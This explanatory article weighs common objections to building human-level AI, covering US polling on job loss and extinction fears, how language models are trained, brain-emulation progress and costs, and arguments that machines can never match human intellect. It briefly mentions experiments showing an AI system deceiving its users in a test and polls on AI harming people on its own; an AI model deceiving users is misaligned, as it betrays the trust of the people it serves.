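# Common objections to advanced AI: brain complexity, job loss, danger and human extinction, and how strong the evidence is for each

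## What the objections are and who holds them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things for which people use intelligence, such as writing, planning, programming or recognising what is in a picture. Several companies openly aim to build human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do, about as well. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all such work. People object to building these systems on four main grounds: the brain is too complicated to replicate, machines would cause mass unemployment, AI is dangerous when people misuse it or when it fails, and superintelligent systems could kill everyone.

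Neither definition draws a sharp line. An older collection of replies to sceptics, *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, concedes that a human-equivalent machine may never exist, just as there is no "bird-level flight", because machines and people will have different strengths. Both definitions require breadth, so superhuman ability at one task is not enough to meet them. A calculator, for example, multiplies far better than any human but cannot be trained as an accountant.

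### The four objections

Each objection has a modest and a strong version, and people often offer evidence for the modest one as if it supported the strong one.

| Objection | Modest version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Brain: nobody can build human-level AI, because the human brain is too complicated to replicate. | Science is far from understanding the brain, so human-level AI is a long way off. | No machine will ever match the human intellect, whatever method its builders use. |
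| Jobs: machines that do people's work as well and more cheaply would cause mass unemployment. | Some jobs go, and the people who held them may be worse off for years. | Most people become unemployable, because no employer has a reason to pay them. |
| Danger: AI does serious harm when people misuse it or when it fails. | Such harm happens and calls for safeguards. | Some of the harm will be catastrophic, and no safeguard can prevent it. |
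| Extinction: a superintelligence acting against human wishes could kill every human. | The chance is too large to ignore. | Extinction is the likely result if anyone builds a superintelligence. |

People who make the brain objection hold that nobody can build human-level AI. The other three objections are reasons not to build it, which matter only if somebody can. The strong brain objection therefore contradicts the strong extinction objection, because if no machine ever matches the human intellect, none will far exceed it. It also removes the main reason for expecting most people to become unemployable. The modest versions are compatible. Someone may think human-level AI is a century away and still expect today's systems to replace call-centre workers or help criminals write malicious software. It is also consistent to argue that the builders will probably fail and that success would be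 worse, but anyone who argues this way no longer claims that success is impossible.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing answered nine objections to the idea that machines could think: that thinking belongs to the immortal soul; that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate; that mathematical logic limits what machines can prove; that machines lack consciousness; that they will never do some particular thing, such as fall in love; that they originate nothing; that the nervous system works continuously while digital computers work in discrete steps; that no set of rules covers all human behaviour; and that people have extrasensory perception. The nervous system objection is the most similar to today's objection about brain complexity, and none of the nine concerns unemployment. Turing called the dreadfulness objection "heads in the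 sand" because people who make it don't want thinking machines to exist and so come to believe that they can't.

### How developers train present systems

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Text goes in, and out comes a probability for every word that might come next (strictly, for every word fragment, or token). The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The developers then run the model through an enormous stock of text. At each point the model gives some probability *p* to the word that really does come next, and the training program computes an error:

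error = −log *p*

The error is small when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Calculus shows which way each weight *w* would have to move to make the error smaller, and the program moves every weight a very small step in that direction:

new *w* = old *w* − step size × (change in error per unit change in *w*)

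After a vast number of these steps, the model has learned grammar, many facts and some ability to reason, because these help it predict text.

A model that only continues text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They first show it examples of good answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from checking the answer or running the code. Developers also connect models to tools, so that a model can search the web or run commands, read the results and carry on for many steps. A system that works this way is called an agent.

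Developers choose the network's layout, the data and the scoring, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished model answers. Developers then test the model, often on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. No step in this process copies a brain, which is relevant to the brain complexity objection. Developers also can't write a goal directly into the system at any step, which is relevant to the extinction objection.

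### Who worries about what

Most of the recent polling comes from the United States, where job loss is among the most common fears about AI. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. In it, 71% said AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more jobs. The polling firm YouGov ran a larger survey for Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, questioning 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Respondents rated their worry about each of 20 possible harms. Job loss ranked first, at 64%, and led in every state, followed nationally by people losing the ability to think for themselves (56%) and misinformation (52%). CBS News (2026) polled 2,064 adults in May and also found that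 most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs overall. In a Quinnipiac University poll of March 2026, 70% expected fewer job opportunities overall, but 30% feared that AI would make their own job obsolete, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly reports that 29% of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March worried about losing their job or some of their hours. That total includes people without work, and the share among those who had a job was about 41%. All these questions are about fewer jobs or lost jobs, which a respondent can expect without thinking that most people will become unemployable, so the results show wide belief in something close to the modest jobs objection.

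Americans worry more about people using AI to cause harm than about AI causing harm on its own. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. Anthropic found the same order, with criminal use, surveillance and terrorism all ahead of AI "going rogue". Most Americans still worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll.

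No pollster seems to have asked the public whether the brain is too complicated to replicate, so the nearest evidence is indirect. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that a majority of US adults believed somebody will develop superhuman AI. Few people could believe this and also hold the strong brain objection. Opinions of present systems are more mixed. In Anthropic's survey, 75% rated AI as good as humans or better at research, but only 44% did so for service and support. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that Americans still think AI does worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, including driving and giving medical advice, though fewer think so than in 2023.

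Concern is lower in many other countries than in the United States. In 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, compared with about half in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea. McClain and Park report that the US share has since risen slightly to 52%.

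### How wording changes the answer

How common belief in the extinction objection appears depends on the question asked. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, found that about a quarter of voters expect extinction. Two polls from September 2026 give much higher figures, one by Quinnipiac and the other for *Politico*, reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The table compares these figures with those from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023) and the Anthropic survey's result for rogue AI, reported in The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

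| Poll | Respondents | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| Anthropic and YouGov, late 2025, in The Decoder | 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Worried about a rogue AI, on a list of 20 harms | 27% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
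| *Politico*, September 2026, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

A person can be concerned about a one-in-fifty chance of death and still think death unlikely, so 73% and 27% could both describe the same public. Respondents can also agree with Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" without accepting much. Some of the gap may be a real change in opinion, since both September polls followed a burst of public warnings from the heads of AI companies. People can also worry about AI without making it a priority, and only 6% of Jain's voters put it among their top two issues. Naming AI may make little difference to concern, since 41% were concerned when YouGov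 asked about "a technology" ending the human race.

Offering a middle option also changes poll results a lot. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% chose harm and 34% good. The sample was 1,397 adults, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Gallup asked about society in general and let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Just over half chose that answer, while 39% chose harm and 9% good.

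The same thing happens with questions about stopping AI. Americans agree broadly that development is too fast: 64% said so in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, describe, and 63% in a February survey in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Support for a halt varies far more:

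- Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until safety is proven, in the Future of Life Institute's survey.
- In the *Politico* poll, 48% chose a pause on the ground that AI is already "good enough", and 31% preferred to continue.
- Given four options by Quinnipiac University, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.
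- Only 27% put slowing AI among their top three ways of making it benefit humanity, in Anthropic's survey, where liability for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%) did better.

The two extremes come from an organisation that wants a pause and a company that sells AI, but the form of the questions could explain the difference even if neither was biased. Many people who accept a pause when it is the only option offered prefer a slowdown when that is also an option. Most Americans support slowing AI down, but probably not stopping it.

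### What counts as evidence

Polls measure what people believe, which may be false. The *Politico* poll's margin of error, 2.2 percentage points, indicates how far the sample's answers may lie from those of all American adults, not whether those adults are right. In an earlier YouGov survey, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% thought the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion, so these answers can hardly be careful estimates of probability. Politics also affects the answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with that worry has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives has gone from 45% to 44%, even though both groups lived through the same advances in AI. Surveys of AI researchers also measure belief, though their respondents know more.

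The objections are supported by four kinds of evidence. The strongest is measured harm, such as a count of lost jobs or of frauds committed with AI, though researchers must still show that AI was the cause. The second strongest is a controlled experiment, in which researchers change one condition, hold the rest fixed and compare the results. An experiment can show that an AI system deceives its users in a test, for example, without showing how often this happens outside the laboratory. A forecast or model is weaker because it depends on assumptions about the future that nobody can yet check. An argument from premises is usually the weakest because it is only as strong as its least certain step, but one with well-supported premises can still be better evidence than a careless experiment.

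The grades rank how well something is known, regardless of how large the harm would be. They also fit some objections better than others. The brain objection is a prediction that machines will fail, so the relevant measurements are of what machines can and cannot do. Human extinction could never reach the top grade because nobody would be left to measure it, so its not having happened is weak evidence that it won't.

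## Whether AI needs a copy of the human brain

The brain objection sounds like one claim, but it rests on two premises:

1. The human brain is too complicated to copy.
2. Building human-level AI requires copying the human brain.

If human-level AI requires a copy of the human brain, and the brain is too complicated to copy, then nobody can build human-level AI. The argument fails if either premise is false. The popular version focuses on the brain's complexity and takes the need to copy it for granted. "Too complicated" can mean too complicated ever to copy, which the strong version of the objection needs, or too complicated to copy with current methods, which supports only the modest version.

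### What copying a brain would involve

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that pass signals to one another across junctions called synapses. Fully copying it means brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from simulation, which only has to match the brain's outputs. In the report's example, a language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would contain the memory, or would show that the writer had lost it.

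*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay from March 2026, explains a practical advantage of emulation by comparing two programs. A weather simulation becomes inaccurate when it runs too far ahead, because its approximations are coarser than the real atmosphere. A program that reproduces the logic of an old games console works for the same reasons as the console, so it runs the games correctly however long anyone plays.

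Building an emulation takes three steps. First, researchers record activity in a living brain to learn which neurons fire, when, and in response to what. They either insert electrodes or genetically alter the neurons to glow when active. Second, they map all the connections between the neurons, called the connectome. This requires a dead brain, which they cut into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, such as splitting one neuron in two or merging two into one.

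The last step is to run the brain as a set of equations, one or more for each neuron. A common simple choice, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats a neuron as a leaking container that fills with electrical charge:

τ × (rate of change of *V*) = (*V*<sub>rest</sub> − *V*) + input

Here *V* is the neuron's voltage, *V*<sub>rest</sub> is the voltage it returns to without input, and τ sets how fast it returns. The input is the sum of the signals from other neurons, each multiplied by the strength of its synapse. When *V* reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires, sends a signal to the neurons it connects to, and resets. The connectome shows which neurons contribute to the input, but it does not directly give τ, the threshold or the synapse strengths, so modellers also need the recordings.

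### How far researchers have got

Progress on all three steps drops steeply as brains get bigger. The table summarizes Zanichelli and colleagues' account of four species.

| Animal | Neurons | Activity recorded at once, neuron by neuron | Connections mapped | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About half the neurons, for minutes | Complete, in about ten individuals | 136 neurons steering a simulated body towards a chemical |
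| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Parts of the brain | Complete | Whole brain with simplified neurons; feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million, near the surface | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Pieces of cortex, such as a column of about 52,000 detailed neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 100 from a single probe, during surgery | One cubic millimetre, less than 0.0001% of the brain, mostly uncorrected | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated connections |

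The worm is the best evidence that copying a brain is harder than it looks. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, but nobody has emulated its brain yet. One reason is that wiring alone does not determine what a brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what would be expected from the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. Worms of the same age can also differ in 40 to 50% of their synaptic connections, so no single map is correct for all of them.

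In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons (2026) attributes the failure to missing data. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into loops, so microscopes lose track of the neurons. A 1980s computer could have run 300 simple model neurons, but nobody had the measurements to set their values. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead. Extending this to 180 steps would take roughly 8,400 worms. Schons's explanation fits the evidence, but only a working emulation would confirm it.

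Fruit flies have given better results. In 2024 the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fly connectome to build a model of more than 127,000 integrate-and-fire neurons. They adjusted only one number, which scaled the strength of all synapses, and the model's predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments in 91% of 164 cases. This is impressive because nearly everything the model got right came from the wiring. But the model covered little of what a fly does, and its neurons were silent unless stimulated, unlike those of a living fly.

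In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's model to an existing simulation of a fly's body and released a video of the simulated fly walking towards food, grooming and eating. Its chief executive announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Contact with simulated sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and the activity spreads through the brain model. The program then reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Their activity sets a speed or direction, or selects grooming or feeding. The body's movement then changes what the fly senses next.

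Eon's engineers set the links between brain and body partly by hand, and the fly walks using controllers that other researchers had already trained to imitate real flies. Eon calls the fly's vision somewhat "decorative", since it barely affects behaviour, and concedes that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a three-line script telling the body to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, even Carboncopies, an organisation that supports brain emulation, objects to calling the demonstration an upload.

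Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, tested whether a simulated fly that walks must have an accurate brain model. Her team connected a model of the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body through a network trained with reinforcement learning. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that the fly walked. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence of a faithful brain model. The test does not show that Eon's brain model contributes nothing, because Eon links brain and body differently. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told the magazine that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy". His earlier comparison with real flies is much better evidence than the video.

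The year's other fly result is more solid. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the September publication of a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, and Google and the Janelia Research Campus worked together on it for a decade. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons, and Januszewski and Jain say that modelling one "remains out of reach".

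One model has as many neurons as a human brain. Researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips also used to train and run AI. The model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. Its wiring came from brain scans that, according to Schons, were a million times too coarse to show single cells, and its neurons had only a tenth to a fifth as many synapses as real ones. The project showed that computers can run a network of that size, but it did not copy anyone's brain.

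### What a human connectome would cost

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron, and at that price a human connectome would cost

86 billion × $100 = $8.6 trillion,

which is more than a quarter of what the United States economy produces in a year. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a three-page digest of the larger report, takes $100 billion as the budget for a human connectome. To stay within it, researchers would have to bring the price down to

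$100 billion ÷ 86 billion = about $1.16 per neuron.

Even $8.6 trillion is too low at present, because mammals' neurons are bigger and have more branches. Schons estimates that correcting tracing errors alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. Experts who corrected a sample of human brain tissue needed over 3.5 hours per neuron, and at that speed a whole brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work. But software is quickly reducing the labour. According to Schons, Google's PATHFINDER system cuts it about 80-fold.

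| Price per neuron | Where the price comes from | Cost for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Correcting errors in rodent neurons today | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Whole process in small animals today | $8.6 trillion |
| $12.50 | Correcting rodent neurons with 80 times less labour | $1.1 trillion |
| $1.16 | Needed for a $100 billion budget | $100 billion |
| $1 | The digest's projection for 2030 | $86 billion |

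The projection for 2030 requires a hundredfold fall within a few years, whereas the earlier fall of about 165-fold took roughly four decades. Automatic correction makes a faster fall plausible, but nobody has yet achieved it for a whole mammal's brain. Schons expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s at the earliest, and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. These forecasts come from people who want governments and donors to fund the field. Shiu is also a co-author of the 2025 report and owns shares in Eon.

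A connectome is only one of the three steps, and recording the neurons' activity may not be possible however much is spent. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can't see single neurons more than a millimetre or two down, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron of a living human brain may be permanently out of reach. If so, anyone emulating a human brain would have to work out the neurons' behaviour from their structure and chemistry, and nobody knows yet whether this is possible. The brain is therefore too complicated to copy today and probably for decades. But there is no comparable evidence that it always will be, since the price of mapping keeps falling and fly models already predict some behaviour from wiring.

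### Birds, aircraft and evolution

The usual reply to the claim that AI requires a copy of the brain is that aircraft fly without copying birds. They have engines instead of muscles, and no feathers or flapping wings. Schons uses the same comparison to explain why language models are not models of brains. Aircraft are a counterexample to the rule that a machine must copy an animal's parts to match what the animal does.

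Intelligence may not be like flight. Engineers could define flight simply and measure lift in a wind tunnel, but nobody has an equally good theory of intelligence. Aircraft also can't do much of what birds do, such as perching on a twig, repairing their own wings or living on seeds. AI might similarly exceed people at some tasks but never cover the full range. That worry is reasonable, but it is separate from whether AI must copy the brain, and the answer depends on what AI systems turn out to be able to do.

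Whether a copy of the brain is needed also depends on what people want the machine to do. The emulation digest compares AI with cut glass, which sparkles like a diamond without being one. Someone who wants to study Alzheimer's disease on a computer needs a copy of the brain, because a language model does not get ill in the way a brain does. But human-level AI only has to do intellectual work about as well as a person, whatever goes on inside it.

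Another argument starts from the existence of human intelligence. A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so a physical object of that size can do everything human intellect does. Evolution produced it through variation and selection, without any understanding. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that if such a process could produce human-level intelligence, people should be able to produce it too, unless something specific prevents them. They can test designs deliberately, borrow ideas from the brain and leave out functions that evolution also had to provide, such as digestion and immunity.

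On this view, the difficulty of copying a human brain is an upper bound on the difficulty of building human-level AI. If copying a brain is possible, it would be one way to build such an AI, and any easier method would lower the difficulty further. People who make the brain objection mistakenly treat the difficulty of copying as a lower bound.

However, the bound may be too high to be much use. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating all the nervous systems in evolution's history within one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> calculations per second. A million of today's AI chips perform about 10<sup>21</sup>, which is far too few to repeat evolution, so the argument depends on finding shortcuts. The evidence from evolution is also subject to a selection effect, because intelligent beings will always find that evolution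 produced intelligence on their own planet, even if this happens on only one planet in a trillion. Crows and octopuses are some evidence against such extreme luck, since both evolved flexible problem-solving separately from primates, but only one lineage reached human level.

The strongest evidence against the premise that engineers must understand a mind to build one comes from how developers make present AI systems. They don't design each part of a large neural network, because training sets its weights. The largest models of late 2025 had about a trillion weights, which Schons estimates is similar to the number of adjustable values in a model of a mouse brain. Such systems already write essays and computer programs, although their builders can't explain most of what the individual weights do. People can therefore build a system that is too complicated for them to understand. This doesn't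 show that training will produce every human ability, because a network learns only what its data and scoring reward.

### How much computing power the brain's work takes

A machine might need more computing power than anybody has, even if it doesn't copy the brain. Carlsmith (2020) investigated this for the funder Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, using four methods and consulting more than 30 experts. The report gives computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition or multiplication.

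The most detailed one counts what the neurons do. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and an average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, then

(10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals per second) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

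Another method takes a part of the nervous system whose job computers can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the computation they need for that job to estimate the whole brain's. The third uses the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at body temperature. At that rate, a 20-watt brain can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second, which limits how much ordinary computation it could be doing. The last method compares how much information brains and computers can move between their parts.

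Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> below 10%. These judgements combine uncertain estimates and span a factor of a million. One Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the low precision common in AI. The top of the neuron-counting estimate, 10<sup>17</sup>, would take about a hundred such chips. Reaching 10<sup>21</sup> would take a million, about the scale of the largest AI data centres that companies are now building. Unless Carlsmith's estimates are far too low, a lack of hardware is not what prevents human-level AI, but the right software is still needed.

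An emulation would need far more computing power, because it has to calculate everything the neurons do, whether or not it helps with the task. On the project's website, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, and 1 to 3 million gigabytes of memory. The estimate is rough. For a mouse, the website gives 5 to 10 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, while the full report gives only about 10<sup>14</sup>. Memory is the tighter limit in any case. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a recent AI chip, holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take at least 3,500 of them. Schons thinks that even 20,000 GPUs would spend most of their time moving data around.

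### The best defence of the objection

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made a stronger case than the popular one. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves, Allen was answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that by 2045 machine intelligence would far exceed all human intelligence. The argument does not require anyone to copy a brain neuron by neuron:

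1. Faster computers are not enough, because human-level AI also needs far better software.
2. To write that software, people need a scientific understanding of how human thinking works.
3. The deeper scientists look into a natural system such as the brain, the more special cases they find and the more complicated their theories become.
4. Understanding of the brain will therefore advance slowly, however fast computers improve.

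Allen and Greaves called the slowing effect in the third step the "complexity brake". They accepted that machines might surpass people one day but denied that it would happen soon, so their argument supports only the modest version of the brain objection.

Kurzweil replied within days, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. Allen and Greaves had written that evolution had refined every structure and circuit of the brain individually, and Kurzweil answered that the genome is too small to specify each one separately. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 million bytes. Much of it repeats, and Kurzweil estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, with perhaps half concerning the brain. The outer layer of the brain alone has some 164 trillion synapses, and describing them at one byte each would take about 200,000 times as much data as the uncompressed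 genome holds. The genome must therefore contain general rules for growing a brain that are used over and over, and those rules might be simple enough to discover.

The calculation shows that the genome doesn't specify every connection in the brain, but the rules could still be hard to find, because a short set of rules can have results that are very hard to work out. DNA also does nothing without a living cell to read it, and an adult brain contains decades of learning that was never in the genome.

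Findings since 2011 support Allen's view of neuroscience. Researchers still have not emulated the worm, and they keep finding processes that the wiring diagram leaves out. Progress in AI has not supported the second step of his argument, that human-level AI requires a theory of human thinking, and the rest of the argument depends on that step. AI has improved enormously without such a theory, mostly because developers trained bigger networks on more data. The complexity brake could still matter if training stops producing improvements before AI reaches human level, since developers might then need the understanding that Allen and Greaves thought essential.

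Other defenders say that intelligence depends on more than neurons and wiring. Bodies certainly matter to brains. Harvard neurobiologist Rachel Wilson describes earlier connectomes as "kind of a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals*. She and her colleagues have published a fly map that adds connections to the body. Chemistry matters too, since the worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that change how neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm model that includes them.

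These facts make the brain harder to copy, but they matter for AI only if nothing else can do the same job. Hunger makes an animal look for food, for instance, but a robot can recharge when its battery is low without hormones. A body may be necessary for learning some things, such as how to handle tools, but engineers can give an AI system a real or simulated one. Human-level AI, as defined here, also covers only intellectual work, much of which people do on a computer.

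The way children learn is a harder problem for AI. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while developers train large language models on trillions. Children also touch things, move around and have adults who correct them, and evolution has prepared their brains for learning. Something in this combination lets people learn from far fewer words than present models need. If some kinds of work offer too few examples for present training methods, developers may have to find out what it is, and studying brains would be one way to do that. They would need to borrow a principle of learning, as aircraft designers borrowed the curved wing from birds, rather than copy all 86 billion neurons.

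## Arguments that machines can never match human intelligence

The strong version of the brain objection is that no way of building AI can match human intelligence, even one that copies nothing from the brain. People often assert this without an argument. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticised a report by AI researchers for doubting, without evidence, that superhuman robots are possible. He asked what evidence there could be that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. Some scholars have tried to prove the strong version with arguments from the mathematics of complex systems, the time learning takes, and logic.

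### Whether anyone can model a mind

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith made the most detailed case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025), which compares human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, breaks their argument into steps. Rapaport is a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. Slightly shortened, the steps are:

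1. The only way to build human-level AI is to reproduce the human mind in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the mind's behaviour.
2. The human mind is a complex system.
3. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. Therefore nobody can build human-level AI.

A complex system here means one that keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts, as a living thing does. An airliner is complicated but not complex in this sense, because engineers can write equations for what its millions of parts do.

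Landgrebe and Smith's October paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), uses the idea of ergodicity to defend the third step. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Dice rolls are ergodic, so one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, as will 6,000 people who roll once each.

Their example of a non-ergodic process is a bet that they take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Across many players, the average growth factor is

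½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

a gain of 5% a round. But a single player who wins about half the time multiplies by 1.5 and by 0.6 equally often, so the typical factor per round is

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5%. Suppose that everybody starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds. The average player ends with about $13,150, but the typical one, with 50 wins and 50 losses, ends with 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players pull up the average, while about 86% of players lose money.

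Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on its examples, but a low average error guarantees good results in future situations only if they come from the same source as the examples, in the same proportions. They say this condition never holds because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. In their view, a model may therefore do very well in training and testing, but there is "no guarantee as to future performance".

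The bet does not support such a broad conclusion. Although it is non-ergodic, two lines of arithmetic describe it. The odds are the same in every round, so a program could learn them from past rounds and work out that players who stake only a quarter of their wealth each time will typically gain about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith accept that real complex systems are much less regular than the bet, but then the obstacle is irregularity, and non-ergodicity alone proves little. Human behaviour also has plenty of regularity. Languages have grammar, for instance, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that language models capture most of it.

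The step from "no guarantee" to "impossible" is weaker still. A doctor who trained in Norway has no mathematical guarantee of diagnosing patients correctly in Kenya, but will probably get most of them right. A system without a guarantee may do well or badly in new situations, and people have to test it to find out. To show that human-level AI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to prove that every learning system does too badly to match humans when circumstances change, and they haven't.

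Rapaport makes a similar complaint about the book. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility of the kind that Turing proved for the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and his proof covers every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Landgrebe and Smith instead go through the known types of mathematical model and find each inadequate. In the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus. The book cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such a revolution. Rapaport answers that nobody before Newton and Leibniz could have foreseen calculus either.

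If the argument were sound, it should also apply to brains. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they don't credit people with a soul that machines lack. They say the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic situations "without any preparation", and that this ability is intelligence. At least one physical system can therefore cope with a changing world even though nobody has a perfect model of that world. Rapaport points out that people act on incomplete models and make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers have never been that reliable.

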